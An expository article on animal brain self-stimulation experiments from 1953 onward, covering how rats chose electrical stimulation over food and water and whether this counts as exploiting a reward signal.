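# Self-stimulation experiments in animals and the selection pressure against exploiting reward

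## Reward signals and what they stand for

In self-stimulation, an animal stimulates its own brain, for example by pressing a lever. James Olds and Peter Milner discovered this behaviour at McGill University in 1953, when they found that rats would work for small electric currents in certain parts of the brain. Olds's Caltech essay *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* lists rabbits, cats, dogs, monkeys, birds, fish and human patients among the later subjects. Researchers use the term "brain stimulation reward" for the effect that makes an animal work for the current again. Writers outside neuroscience often cite self-stimulation as proof that an animal will exploit its own reward system once it can.

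In an early experiment, a rat that had gone 24 hours without food stopped for electrical brain stimulation halfway along a path to a helping of mash and never went on to eat. Olds described the rat in *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* (*Scientific American*, 1956), and Thompson (1999) reprints the passage in *James Olds*, a memoir of him. *Dopamine and Beyond*, a review of later research, also describes rats that pursue stimulation in preference to food and water. One would expect a hungry rat to go to food, since rats that starved beside a meal would have left few descendants. To understand whether something went wrong, and what, one needs to know what a reward is and why animals have rewards.

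### Reinforcement and the lever

A reinforcer is an event that, when it depends on an action, makes the animal more likely to repeat that action. The usual apparatus for studying reinforcers is the Skinner box, a small enclosure with a lever that releases a reward. It is named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner. A rat new to the box leans on the lever by accident while exploring, and a food pellet drops. If the pellet is a reinforcer, the rat starts to press more often. An experimenter can speed this up by shaping the behaviour, first rewarding any step towards the lever, then only a touch, then only a press.

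The same procedure measures brain stimulation reward when a brief current replaces the pellet. Olds used a very small box with a very large lever, so that rats often pressed it by accident, and measured the rate of pressing. He counted the current as rewarding if the rate rose to about one press a second, and as aversive if the rat tried the lever once or twice and then kept away. This measure of behavior gives no information about what the animal feels, and "reward" in this literature need not mean pleasure.

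*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* reserves the word "reward" for things that an animal will perform an arbitrary action to obtain. A rat that learns to press a lever meets this standard because its natural way of feeding doesn't involve levers, but a creature that moves up a chemical gradient towards nutrients by a fixed response does not. In a passage from the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record*, Skinner called Olds's discovery an important step towards the physiology of reinforcement, though he saw "puzzling differences" between behaviour sustained by current and behaviour sustained by food.

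### Why an animal needs a reward signal

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, but an animal cannot use its number of descendants to decide what to eat, because that result comes far too late. In *Computational Foundations of Natural Intelligence*, van Gerven (2017) argues that animals cannot sense the causal links between their behaviour and their long-term survival, so they must rely on what they can sense. Researchers who study animal behaviour therefore treat rewards as proximate goals, which, in the words of *Neuroethology of reward and decision making*, "tend to enhance survival and mating success".

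A reward signal is the activity inside an agent that strengthens the behaviour preceding it and guides later choices. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) object to the common view that rewards come from the outside world. Sugar, for example, is outside the animal, but the animal's nervous system produces the reward. Some of these responses are primary, meaning that they evolved, and others are secondary, meaning that the animal learned them because a stimulus such as a click reliably came before something like a food pellet. If every reward arises inside the animal, anything that acts on the right part of the nervous system can produce one, even without sugar.

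A good reward signal can include things that do not directly add to reproductive success. Singh and colleagues showed this with a simulated creature on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The creature's fitness rose by one at every time step on which it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty creature could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward schemes and let the creature learn under each for a lifetime of 75,000 steps. Every scheme that beat the best hunger-only scheme also penalised thirst. The most successful penalty was only 0.04, on a scale where rewards could range from −1 to 1. Some schemes rewarded freedom from thirst so highly that the creature kept itself well watered and its fitness suffered.

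Freedom from thirst was a proxy there, a measurable quantity that stands in for what matters. Sweetness is a familiar proxy for the energy in food. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that almost any complex system with a goal will have to rely on proxies, because it often cannot observe the goal directly or foresee all the consequences of an action, and it must rank very different options. A rat choosing between a drink and a meal, for example, needs a common scale to compare them.

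Proxy exploitation means raising a proxy, or the reward signal itself, without the benefit that it normally indicates. The dead rats in the title of John and colleagues' paper come from Hanoi, where in 1902 French officials paid a bounty on rat tails to reduce the rat population. Rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, and some residents began to breed rats. The residents knew what they were doing, but John and colleagues hold that the same failure can occur without such knowledge. The pressure towards it arises when feedback favours whatever raises the proxy and some ways of raising the proxy do not serve the goal. A rat pressing a lever to stimulate its own brain can meet both conditions without understanding how its brain works.

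### One meal

A rat's body tends to hold certain variables, such as temperature and blood glucose, near particular values called set points. In mathematical models of motivation, drive is a number that measures how far these variables are from their set points. When a rat has not eaten for a day, its energy is below its set point, so its drive is high, and a meal will lower it.

A rat smells grain, follows the smell and bites. Its taste receptors respond to the sugars and starches well before digestion has released much of their energy, so the taste predicts the benefit. The brain combines this prediction with signals about the body's state, so the same mouthful is worth much more to a hungry rat than to a full one. The result is the reward signal, also called a value signal because it ranks the grain against other things the rat could be doing. The signal keeps the rat eating and strengthens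 the neural connections that led it to the grain, so the rat returns sooner next time. Meanwhile, glucose enters the blood, the energy deficit shrinks and the drive to eat falls. The taste then loses its appeal, and the rat stops eating.

In *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward*, Rolls, Burton and Mora (1980) examined 764 neurons in and near the monkey hypothalamus that current at self-stimulation sites could activate. Of these, 13.6% also responded to the sight or taste of food when the monkey was hungry, but not when it was full. The taste responses varied with the concentration of the substance and did not depend on mouth movements, so the cells were not merely registering chewing. The current therefore activates some of the same circuitry as food. But most of the cells it activated did not respond to food, and the recordings do not show which cells make the current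 rewarding.

The rat's meal is an example of anchoring, which means making reward depend on a variable that affects survival, here the body's energy deficit. With anchoring, the rat seeks food when eating will benefit it and is free to do other things afterwards. But the deficit affects behaviour only through a series of signals, which can fail at the cue, at the sensing of bodily need, or at the value signal.

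Sweetness is a cue for energy, and the cue fails when a sweetener has no calories. Sweetness is worth most to a hungry animal, so making its value depend on hunger does not protect against this failure. Learning from what happens after eating can help. *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* divides feeding into seeking, eating and a phase after eating, and holds that all three contribute to reward and can guide later behaviour. *Preferences for fat, sugar, and oral-sensory food qualities in monkeys and humans* describes an experiment in which monkeys chose between visual cues for liquid foods that differed in fat and sugar content. Each cue was rewarded with a probability of either 0.8 or 0.2, and the probabilities kept changing. The monkeys' learning and choices depended on the nutrients as well as the probabilities, so a cue's value to them was not fixed.

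The brain misreads the body's needs when it receives signals of a deficit that does not exist. It does not measure the body's fat and sugar directly but depends on hormones, nerves and the composition of the blood, and an experimenter can interfere with any of these or with the cells that receive them. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, current that rats did not have to work for, delivered through certain electrodes, mostly in the hypothalamus, caused them suddenly to eat, drink or mate. Anchoring reward to bodily need works against the animal in such a case, because the reward still depends on need as it should but the reading of need is false.

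The value signal fails when something raises it directly, without food, taste or a deficit. According to John and colleagues, addictive drugs do this by interfering with the signal that normally marks an action as worth repeating. The brain then strengthens whatever the animal did to get the drug, and other activities lose value by comparison. They add that natural selection could not have prepared animals for every chemical that can do this, and the same is surely true of electrodes. Whether anchoring can still protect the animal depends on where need enters the circuit. If hunger acts only on the steps before the value signal, a current that starts at the value signal bypasses hunger's effect.

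### Where the electrodes go

A few brain structures recur in the experiments. The lateral hypothalamus is the outer part of the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. *The role of the lateral hypothalamus and orexin in ingestive behavior* describes it as integrating the state of the body with motivation and reward. The medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres connecting the forebrain with the midbrain, runs through the lateral hypothalamus. Animals seek stimulation most strongly in this bundle. The septal area lies further forward and sends fibres into the bundle. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, X-ray images put the tip of Olds's first successful electrode in or near the septal area.

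Dopamine neurons have their cell bodies in the midbrain and send fibres forward through the same bundle, releasing dopamine at their far ends. *Updating dopamine reward signals* treats their activity as a reward signal that adjusts the values that guide later decisions, and *The Convergence Model* reports a consensus that they play a crucial part in self-stimulation. They may not fully explain it, though. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* notes that self-stimulation also works in the cerebral cortex and the cerebellum.

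An electrode in this region can alter both the reading of need and the value signal. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that every rat that ate when the current came on also stimulated itself at a high rate, and that the experimenters could not produce the eating without the reward. This was hard to reconcile with the leading theory of the time, that animals learn only when something relieves a discomfort such as hunger, because the rats worked to turn on a current that apparently made them hungrier. Thompson recounts that in 1971 Olds and two colleagues partly separated the effects with microelectrodes, which are finer. They found places where stimulation produced only drinking, only eating or only self-stimulation, and a region where it produced a mixture. A result from an ordinary electrode therefore seldom shows which link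 of the chain the current has broken.

### Two questions

The experiments show animals exploiting their own reward systems only if the current acts as a reward, rather than simply forcing the animal's movements, and brings none of the benefit that reward normally indicates. The clearest sign would be self-deprivation, in which an animal chooses brain stimulation over food or water it needs. Because an experimenter opened the skull, placed the wire and connected the lever, the experiments can show that a reward system is exploitable without showing that animals would find a way to exploit it by themselves.

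The argument that anchoring prevents such exploitation is evolutionary. Animals that could easily raise their reward signal without doing anything useful would have neglected feeding and breeding, so selection should have tied reward to energy, water and salt. But ancestral rats never encountered electrodes, and selection cannot prepare an animal for a threat its ancestors never faced. Experimenters can test part of the argument by measuring how hard a rat works for the current when it is hungry and when it is fed. If it works harder when hungry, then need affects the reward signal, as anchoring requires. That would not show that anchoring protects the rat, however, because a starving rat that presses faster for current instead of eating is worse off.

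## The first self-stimulation experiments, 1953 to 1959

James Olds arrived at McGill in 1953 with a doctorate in psychology and almost no experience of working on brains. He joined the laboratory of Donald Hebb, who gave him a free hand, and Peter Milner, then a graduate student, taught him to implant electrodes. Olds aimed at the reticular formation, a part of the midbrain that helps control sleep and waking. He first had to find out whether a rat would seek, avoid or ignore current there. Researchers at Yale had recently found that animals learned to avoid current in some parts of the brain. According to *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a review written in the 1960s in Olds's department at Michigan, Olds more or less expected the same result.

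The electrode missed the midbrain, which Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, attributes to Olds's inexperience with the surgery. Norgren, who was later Olds's student, adds that an X-ray showed the tip well forward of the midbrain, but the rat died before the tests were over and Olds and Milner could not recover its brain to find the electrode's exact position. Milner had already seen rats avoid current in the reticular formation, and according to *Olds et Milner* (Barbara, 2019), he at first suspected that Olds's rat was abnormal.

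### From the corner to the lever

Olds put the rat in a large open box and pressed a button to give it a brief current whenever it entered one corner. The rat returned to the corner several times, then wandered off and fell asleep. The next day it seemed even more interested in the corner. At first, Olds thought the current was making the rat curious.

Olds changed his mind when he found that he could steer the rat. He gave a short burst of current each time it took a step towards corner B, and it got there within five minutes. With a burst for every step in the right direction and a longer series on arrival, he could bring the rat to almost any spot in the box. In his Caltech essay *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, Olds recalls that an independent observer chose the destination, so Olds was not just rewarding the rat for going where it was already headed.

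Olds next put the rat on a T-shaped platform, where it received current if it turned right. It soon turned right every time. When Olds moved the current to the left, the rat switched too, though it needed some guidance. Later, when the rat had gone a day without food, Olds put mash at the ends of both arms and gave the current halfway down the right arm. The rat could have eaten by turning left or by walking on, but it passed up the mash for the current. This is weak evidence that rats will deprive themselves of food for stimulation, because it comes from one rat after one day's fast. Later experimenters tested the idea with more animals and longer deprivation.

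Until then, Olds had controlled the current himself. The laboratory had no Skinner box, so Milner built one to let the rat control the current with a lever. In Olds's 1956 account, which Thompson reprints, the first rat in the box took two to five minutes to learn and then pressed about once every five seconds, receiving about a second of current each time. After half an hour the experimenter turned the current off, and the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. Once the current was back on, a single free burst of current started it pressing again.

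### The paper of 1954

*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) announced the discovery and reported on 15 male rats with electrodes in nine brain structures. SimpleStudy's revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, and NeuWrite West's science blog post, *Olds & Milner, 1954*, describe the procedure. The rats had three days to recover from surgery. For three hours on each day of testing, pressing a lever delivered current, and for the next 30 minutes it did nothing. The experimenters gave each rat just enough voltage, between 0.5 and 5 volts, to noticeably affect its behaviour. They divided the time into 30-second intervals and counted those in which the rat pressed at least once.

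Some rats had 12 hours with the current on and others only six, so Olds and Milner compared the first six hours for all of them. These are the results as SimpleStudy gives them:

| Structure holding the electrode | Rats | Intervals with a press, current on | Intervals with a press, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate cortex | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
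| Hippocampus | 1 | 11% | 14% |
| Corpus callosum | 1 | 6% | 3% |
| Caudate nucleus | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial lemniscus | 1 | 0% | 4% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |
| Tegmentum | 2 | 2–77% | 1–81% |

Comparing presses with the current on and off matters because a rat in a small box will press a large lever by accident. Accidental presses should be about equally common in both conditions, and the rat with an electrode in the caudate nucleus did press about equally often in both. The four septal rats pressed far more when pressing delivered current. The two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate, a relay for hearing, pressed only when the current was off, so the current evidently drove them away from the lever. The tegmentum figures are harder to interpret because the ranges do not show whether the rat that pressed in 77% of intervals with the current on was also the one that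 pressed in 81% with it off.

The sample was small, with only one or two rats for every structure except the septal area. The score also doesn't measure how fast a rat pressed, since one press in an interval counts the same as 50. Olds and Milner described their control over the septal rats as "extreme, possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward previously used in animal experimentation", but the experiment could not test that comparison because the rats received no other reward. Their main claim was cautious, and Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* quotes them as saying they had "perhaps located a system" in the brain for producing reward. A Montreal newspaper, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Reinforcement or Reward in Learning*, was less careful and suggested that the discovery might "prove the key to human behavior".

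Popular accounts often say that one of these early rats pressed the lever 7,500 times in 12 hours. That is 625 presses an hour, or about one every six seconds, which is close to the rate of the first rat in Milner's box. The number is plausible but unconfirmed, since neither of the two summaries gives it, nor does Olds's 1958 review. If it comes from the 1954 experiment, the 12 hours were spread over four days, with three hours of current a day.

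### Mapping the brain and answering the sceptics

The effect was hard to repeat at first. Some rats with electrodes aimed at or near the original point sought the current, while others seemed to dislike it. Olds therefore set out to map the brain, and *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reviews the results. In one early experiment he implanted 76 electrodes to try to sample points in the midbrain and forebrain at random. Rats stimulated themselves repeatedly at 36 of the points and avoided the current at 11, and at the other 29 it had no effect on motivation. Olds later gave lower figures in his Caltech essay, with a quarter to a third of the tested points rewarding and about one in 12 clearly aversive. By either count, an electrode placed almost blindly in a rat's brain has a fair chance of producing reward, so his first rat was less unusual than the story of the missed target suggests.

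For the mapping, Olds placed a pedal where a rat would step on it while looking out of the box's only opening. Without any reward, rats pressed about 25 times in the first hour and five times or fewer in later hours. With rewarding current, they pressed 200 times or more even in the first hour. With the electrode at the best points, rats searched the box eagerly after their first burst of current, and once they had found the pedal two or three times, they pressed it once or twice a second.

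The rates reached 7,000 an hour at one site in the midbrain and were often about 5,000 in the posterior hypothalamus, but were only about 200 at the front of the forebrain. These differences may not measure how rewarding each place is. In part of the septal area, Olds found that the rate jumped to its maximum at a current of 10 microamperes and stayed there up to 150. He concluded that a stronger current reaches cells further from the electrode's tip, and that the rate depends on how many of those cells produce reward.

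Arousal may also affect the rate of pressing. Olds's Caltech essay describes rats so drunk that they lay flat. A few bursts of current restored their muscle tone, and they then stimulated themselves until the experimenter cut the supply and they sank back into a stupor. Warren Roberts, one of the Yale researchers, found places in cats' brains where an animal confined near the lever would press very fast but would leave the box if it could. Fast pressing therefore does not prove that an animal would choose the current if it could leave.

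Olds's colleagues raised similar doubts. Some suggested that the current merely excited the rat, and that an excited rat in a small box with a large lever was bound to press it. Others proposed that each burst left something like an itch, which the next burst relieved. Olds responded with a maze experiment that compared eight rats running for current with seven running for food. All of them had gone 24 hours without eating. The rats running for current learned almost as quickly as those running for food, and by the end they ran just as fast.

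The first maze run of each day was the most informative, because the rats had received no current since the day before. The average time for that run fell from more than 100 seconds on the first day to about 50, 30 and then 12 seconds on the next three days. Excitement from a recent burst of current cannot explain this improvement. An itch is also an unlikely explanation, because it would have to last a day and guide a rat through a maze. In other experiments, rats pressed one pedal as many as 100 times to get access to a second pedal that delivered the current.

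To measure how strongly rats wanted the current, Olds used a box with a lever at each end and an electrified grid between them. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, then had to cross the grid to get three more bursts at the other. Olds increased the shock to its feet until it refused to cross. Well-fed rats working for brain stimulation tolerated much stronger shocks than rats working for food after 24 hours without it. In the 1958 review, Olds judged the drive for stimulation to be at least twice as strong as a day's hunger in some cases. In the Caltech essay, he wrote that the rats working for stimulation took four times as much foot shock.

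The current may have dulled the pain, which weakens the comparison. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* itself concludes that rewards tend to reduce sensitivity to pain. *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement* reports apparent relief from pain or anxiety with electrodes near the olfactory cortex, but not with electrodes at some places in the hypothalamus. If a rat's feet hurt less after each visit to the lever, its willingness to cross overstates how much it wanted to reach the other side.

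### Satiation or exhaustion

A rat working for food slows down as it fills up. Olds wanted to know whether rats pressing for brain stimulation would slow down too. When he gave rats an hour a day, they usually pressed at a steady rate, and kept this up for as many months as he tested them. He then left the stimulation available for 48 hours. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then woke and went back to pressing at the same rate. Olds reported that rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus typically kept pressing for as long as they physically could.

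In the 1958 review, the rate of 5,000 presses an hour comes from daily one-hour sessions, and the rat that pressed through a day and a night averaged less than half that rate. Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, a textbook caption, mentions rats that pressed for 24 hours without rest, "as often as 5,000 times per hour", which readers may take to mean that a rat kept up that rate all day.

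Rats with electrodes in the forebrain behaved differently. One with an electrode in the septal area pressed 1,000 times an hour when the current was available for an hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in 24 hours when it was available around the clock. This looks like satiation, although the current had given the rat nothing its body could use. So a rat's loss of interest in a reward does not show that the reward met a need. The picture of a rat pressing until it drops is accurate only for some electrode sites.

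Stein and Ray (1959), in *Self-Regulation of Brain-Stimulating Current Intensity in the Rat*, tested how much current a rat would take if it could set the level itself. They gave rats two levers that each delivered a brief burst of stimulation when pressed. One lever also raised the current by a small step, and the other lowered it. *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1* shows the records of two rats, tested for 360 and 240 minutes, in sessions that alternated between five minutes with stimulation and five minutes without. Each rat kept the current within a fairly narrow range by switching levers now and then.

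Chance is unlikely to produce this result. If a rat chose between the levers at random, the current would drift, and after 10,000 presses it would typically be about 100 steps from where it began. If more current had always been better, the rats would have kept pressing the lever that raised it. Too much current must therefore have been worse than a moderate amount. Olds's mapping suggests a possible reason. He found that raising the current in the middle of the hypothalamus sometimes slowed the pressing, apparently because the wider field had reached neighbouring cells that produce aversion. The rats in Stein and Ray's experiment may have settled on the level with the best balance of reward and aversion. Although they limited the strength of each burst, they kept working for the current for hours.

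### The trouble for drive-reduction theory

In the early 1950s many psychologists believed that all reward is the reduction of a drive. They thought of a drive as a physical flood of signals that entered the brain when an animal lacked food or was injured, whereas today's mathematical models represent it as a number. This excitation was supposed to be unpleasant and to stir the animal into action. When an action reduced the excitation, the brain was supposed to strengthen the connection that had led to the action. In this theory, reward was a decrease in the excitation and punishment was an increase.

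The theory also seemed to fit evolution. Its defenders asked why natural selection would have kept behaviour that did not repair damage or make up a deficit. The theory is a very strict form of anchoring, in which only relief from a need can reward an animal. If it were true, a reward could never mislead an animal that was not already in some kind of distress.

Olds's rats worked to add excitation to their brains. Many of them were well fed and had no obvious need for the current to relieve. Added excitation was also rewarding in more of the brain than it was punishing, which is odd if the brain generally tends to calm itself down. That theory was also hard to reconcile with rewarding currents that made rats eat, apparently by making them hungrier. One rat ate almost 50% more under stimulation, and pressed over 1,000 times an hour for the same current.

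Defenders of the theory still had some replies, two of which Olds mentioned himself. The current might have reduced some other drive that had been competing with hunger. It might also have reached two neighbouring groups of cells, one for drive and one for reward, since it seemed to fire cells at least half a millimetre from the tip. Another reply was that the rat felt an itch between bursts, which the current relieved. But this doesn't easily explain why the rat pressed for the first burst of the day. Current in some parts of the hypothalamus also rewarded rats without relieving pain or anxiety, which counts against relief as a general explanation. If defenders suppose a discomfort whose only sign is the rat's willingness to press, no experiment could count against the theory.

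These results rule out the view that reward is simply a fall in excitation, but reward could still be linked to need. A brain could signal that a deficit is shrinking by making certain cells fire more, and an electrode that fires those cells would reward the rat without reducing the deficit.

### Is the rat gaming anything?

The experimenters wired the lever to the rats' reward circuitry, so writers who describe the rats as gaming that circuitry credit them with the experimenters' work. The rat learned only that pressing the lever led to something that made it want to press again. A rat that presses for pellets learns the same kind of link, and Olds's results show how alike the two cases are. His rats learned a maze for current about as they would for food, and his first rat at the lever gave up after about seven presses when pressing stopped working. When Olds steered a rat around the box,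 there was no lever and he controlled the current with a button, so any exploitation of the reward system was his.

Olds seems to have imagined the rat as puzzled. Paul Shinkman, who worked in Olds's laboratory in the 1960s, recalls in Thompson's memoir that Olds used to act out the moment of discovery. He played a rat that looked up at the experimenter and didn't know what it had just done, but was keen to do it again.

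Proxy exploitation requires no more understanding than that, but "gaming" suggests that the rat distinguishes the signal from the food or safety it usually indicates, and pursues the signal for its own sake. None of the 1950s experiments tested this.

A real test would have to show behaviour that the rat could not have learned by ordinary trial and error, so its first response would matter most. Suppose an experimenter unplugs the cable and leaves the loose end within reach. A rat that has only learned to press should press a few times and then stop. A rat that tried to reconnect the cable, though it had never gained anything by handling it, would show some grasp of how the current reaches its brain. Even this would not show that the rat had any idea of its own reward system, because a clever rat with no such idea might clear a blocked food chute for the same sort of reason.

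Stronger evidence would come from a rat that recognised different ways of acting on its reward system as the same kind of thing. The experimenter could let the rat learn about current at several sites in its brain, a drug that works on the same circuit, and foods that it will work equally hard to get. The experimenter could then stimulate a new site and test whether the rat groups it with the other sites and the drug, and treats them all differently from food. For instance, the rat might eat before a long session with the new current, even though that current had never made it go hungry. It would be difficult to make sure that the rat was not grouping the sites and the drug simply because they felt alike.

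Stein and Ray's rats do not meet this standard, even though they adjusted their own stimulation. Each press changed the current by one step, and the rat felt the result at once. The rats could therefore learn to use the levers the way a person learns to set a shower's temperature without knowing how the plumbing works. Ordinary learning was also enough to keep one of Olds's rats pressing the pedal for 26 hours.

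## Choice tests: stimulation against food and water

Olds's experiments did not show a rat pressing its lever until it starved to death, though many people know self-stimulation from that story. Some of his rats pressed for a day or more, but a healthy rat can survive a day without food, and his hungry rat on the T-shaped platform passed up only one meal. To test the story, an experimenter has to keep rats hungry, offer them food and current at the same time, and weigh them over several days.

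### An hour a day to eat

Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, gave rats only one hour a day to work for food, and in that hour the rats could work for brain stimulation instead. Ten rats had electrodes aimed at the medial forebrain bundle near the back of the hypothalamus, and four had electrodes in the septal area. Six of the ten spent so much of the hour working for stimulation that they ate too little to maintain their weight. The other four and all the septal rats maintained theirs.

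Researchers call this result self-starvation, referring to the rats' choices and weight loss rather than to deaths. *The self-deprivation phenomenon* (Rossi and Stutz, 1978) and Shizgal's *On the neural computation of utility* both discuss the experiment, and neither mentions a rat dying. A rat that kept losing weight would presumably die eventually, but an experimenter who weighs it daily can feed it before then.

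Under the one-hour limit, time spent on stimulation was time lost for eating. A laboratory rat eats roughly 15 grams of dry food a day, which is about 330 of the 45-milligram pellets common in such experiments, or one every 11 seconds for the whole hour. A rat that spent half the hour on stimulation would have to eat twice as fast in the other half. Routtenberg and Kuznesof reported in 1967 that rats without electrodes also starved themselves when they lived with a running wheel and could eat only at set times.

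A rat at a lever can press again without moving, so it may keep pressing partly because it is already there. In 1965 Spies avoided this problem by giving hungry rats separate choices between food and current, and found that whether they neglected food depended on where the electrode was. Rossi and Stutz also reported that electrode position mattered. Rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus preferred the current even during long periods without food, while rats with electrodes elsewhere found the current rewarding but did not prefer it to food.

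### Thirst and the strength of the current

Morgan and Mogenson ran a similar test with thirsty rats in 1966. At the current that best sustained self-stimulation, the rats pressed one lever for stimulation and ignored a second lever that delivered water. When the researchers lowered the current, the rats pressed mostly for water.

Mogenson (1969), in *Effects of drugs on the preference between electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus and water*, tested eight rats that had gone 23 hours without water. The levers for current and water were six inches apart on the same wall, and each test lasted 15 minutes. At 20 to 30 microamperes, the rats pressed only for current. At 12 to 20 microamperes, they pressed for both, and some pressed for water at least as often as for current.

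These rats risked little by ignoring the water lever, because Mogenson gave them water in their home cages for 45 minutes after each test. Their choice is therefore weaker evidence of self-deprivation than it would be if they had no other chance to drink.

Once the rats were dividing their presses between current and water, Mogenson gave them drugs to see whether the balance would shift. After a control injection of salt water, four rats receiving 0.2-second bursts averaged 641 presses for current and 327 for water. After amphetamine, they averaged 1,428 for current and less than one for water. One of the four had favoured water after the control injection, with 416 presses against 296 for current, but after amphetamine it pressed 1,182 times for current and twice for water. Amphetamine makes brain stimulation more rewarding and also reduces thirst, so Mogenson thought both effects contributed.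 Phenobarbital, a sedative that makes rats drink more, moved the balance back towards water.

Rats chose current over plain water, but sweetening the water could also change their choice. In 1968 Phillips, Morgan and Mogenson reported that rats switched away from the lever that delivered current, even at its best strength, when the other lever delivered water sweetened with saccharin, glucose or sucrose. Saccharin contains no usable energy, so it made the drink taste better without making it more useful to a thirsty rat.

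The choice also depends on whether the rat has just received stimulation. Shizgal, a neuroscientist at Concordia University in Montreal, describes two experiments in which thirsty rats chose between water and current. They chose water unless the experimenters had given them some free stimulation shortly beforehand, in which case they chose the current. Shizgal's explanation is that a large recent reward makes the rat expect more of the same kind. If he is right, a rat that can press as often as it likes keeps itself in the condition that favours the current, because each burst comes soon after the last. It might therefore neglect water for an hour even though it would have chosen water if the experimenter had kept the current off for a while before each choice.

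### False satiety or a better offer

Spies thought that a hungry rat ignores food because current in the lateral hypothalamus sets off the signals that normally follow a meal. The rat would then stop being hungry even though its body still lacked energy. Routtenberg and Lindy proposed a related explanation, in which the current reduces eating by changing the rat's temperature and blood glucose and making it more active.

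Stutz, Rossi and Bowring rejected the idea of false satiety in 1971. They argued that the rat is still hungry but chooses the current over food because the current is a very strong reward and arrives the moment the rat presses. The difference matters for anchoring because false satiety would mean the rat misreads its need, whereas on their account it may read its need correctly and still not eat.

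Rossi and Stutz reasoned that if rats simply prefer the current to food, the same rats should also prefer it to water. Of the 16 rats they tested, 11 had electrodes aimed at the medial forebrain bundle in the lateral hypothalamus. The other five had electrodes further forward, three in the septal region and two in the preoptic area. They adjusted the current for each rat to produce the fastest pressing they could get without convulsions or disruptive movements.

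The first test used water. The rats could drink only during a 30-minute session each day, so a rat that neglected water here really did go without. The experiment had four stages:

1. The rats pressed a lever for water, 0.1 millilitres at a time, until their daily rates were steady.
2. For four days, a second lever on the opposite wall delivered current, and the rats could use either lever. A tape recorder stored the exact timing of the stimulation each rat gave itself.
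3. Rossi and Stutz switched off the lever for current and waited until the rats were again pressing steadily for water.
4. For four more days, only the water lever worked, while the tape gave each rat the same pattern of current that it had given itself in the second stage.

After a two-week break with plenty of food and water, the rats went through the same stages with food pellets in place of water.

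Rossi and Stutz counted a rat as depriving itself if it pressed for water or food at less than half its earlier rate on all four days of competition, with no increase over those days. Eight of the 16 rats met this standard for water, and the same eight met it for food. These rats neglected both almost completely, while the other eight kept working for both. If neglecting water were unrelated to neglecting food, the chance of picking out the same eight rats twice would be one in 12,870.

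One weakness of this comparison is that every rat took the water test first. After four days of learning to ignore the opposite lever, a rat might have kept ignoring it in the food test. Rossi and Stutz made this less likely by retraining the rats to press that lever for pellets before offering the current again, but testing half the rats with food first would have settled the question.

The tape was their test of false satiety. If the current makes a thirsty rat feel as though it has drunk, the rat should neglect water whether it triggers the current itself or a tape recorder does. If the rat neglects water because it prefers the current, the tape removes the conflict, since the rat no longer has to work for the current and can spend its time working for water.

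During the replay, the rats, including the eight that had neglected both food and water, did not press significantly less for either than they had just before it. The current had therefore not made them feel full or too agitated to work a lever. Stutz, Rossi and Bowring had found the same with food in 1971. In a separate test, Rossi and Stutz gave the rats 30 seconds of current at a time with food, water and wooden blocks within reach. None ate, drank or gnawed in response, so there was no sign that the electrodes were acting on hunger or thirst.

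The eight self-depriving rats pressed more for food during the replay than they had during recovery. Rossi and Stutz suspected that the rats were still making up for the weight they had lost. Alternatively, some of the replayed bursts may have arrived just after a press for food and rewarded it. If so, the replay could have hidden a mild satiety effect, because the current would have strengthened the response used to measure hunger. Withholding current for a few seconds after each press for food would remove this problem.

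Mogenson's rats provide further evidence against false satiety. He had chosen those eight from a group of 20 because longer, 1.2-second bursts of current made them drink from a tube above the lever. The same rats ignored the water lever when the current was strong. Stimulation that made a rat drink seems unlikely to have also made it feel that it had drunk enough.

Self-stimulation may cause false satiety at some electrode sites, although this does not explain why Rossi and Stutz's rats went without food and water. Sadowski, in *Acta Neurobiologiae Experimentalis*, describes dogs that refused attractive food when they stimulated themselves in certain parts of the forebrain. He interpreted this as a strong but brief satiety. Self-stimulation also raised body temperature in dogs and rats, as a meal does.

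Free stimulation can also affect eating when it lasts much longer. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* (2015) describes an experiment in which rats received continuous current in the medial forebrain bundle on both sides of the brain for up to six weeks. They lost weight at first, but their weight levelled off within one to three weeks and then rose while the current was still on. The paper presents this as a refutation of the idea that such stimulation overrides the need to eat. But the rats did not have to give up anything to get the current, so they had no reason to skip meals. The experiment shows that prolonged stimulation does not necessarily destroy a rat's appetite, which fits the outbidding explanation and does not contradict the choice tests.

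Rossi and Stutz could not tell whether the self-depriving rats neglected food because the current was more rewarding or because of something else about the part of the brain it stimulated. Seven of these eight rats had electrodes squarely in the medial forebrain bundle, and the eighth had one in the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain where the bundle's fibres come together. None of the other rats had an electrode in the bundle where it is compact. The self-depriving rats had also pressed much faster for current before the choice tests began. Separating the two explanations would require an electrode site outside the bundle that produced equally fast pressing, and Rossi and Stutz knew of no one who had found one. Mogenson's results favour the strength of the reward, because he changed his rats' choices by turning down the current without moving the electrodes.

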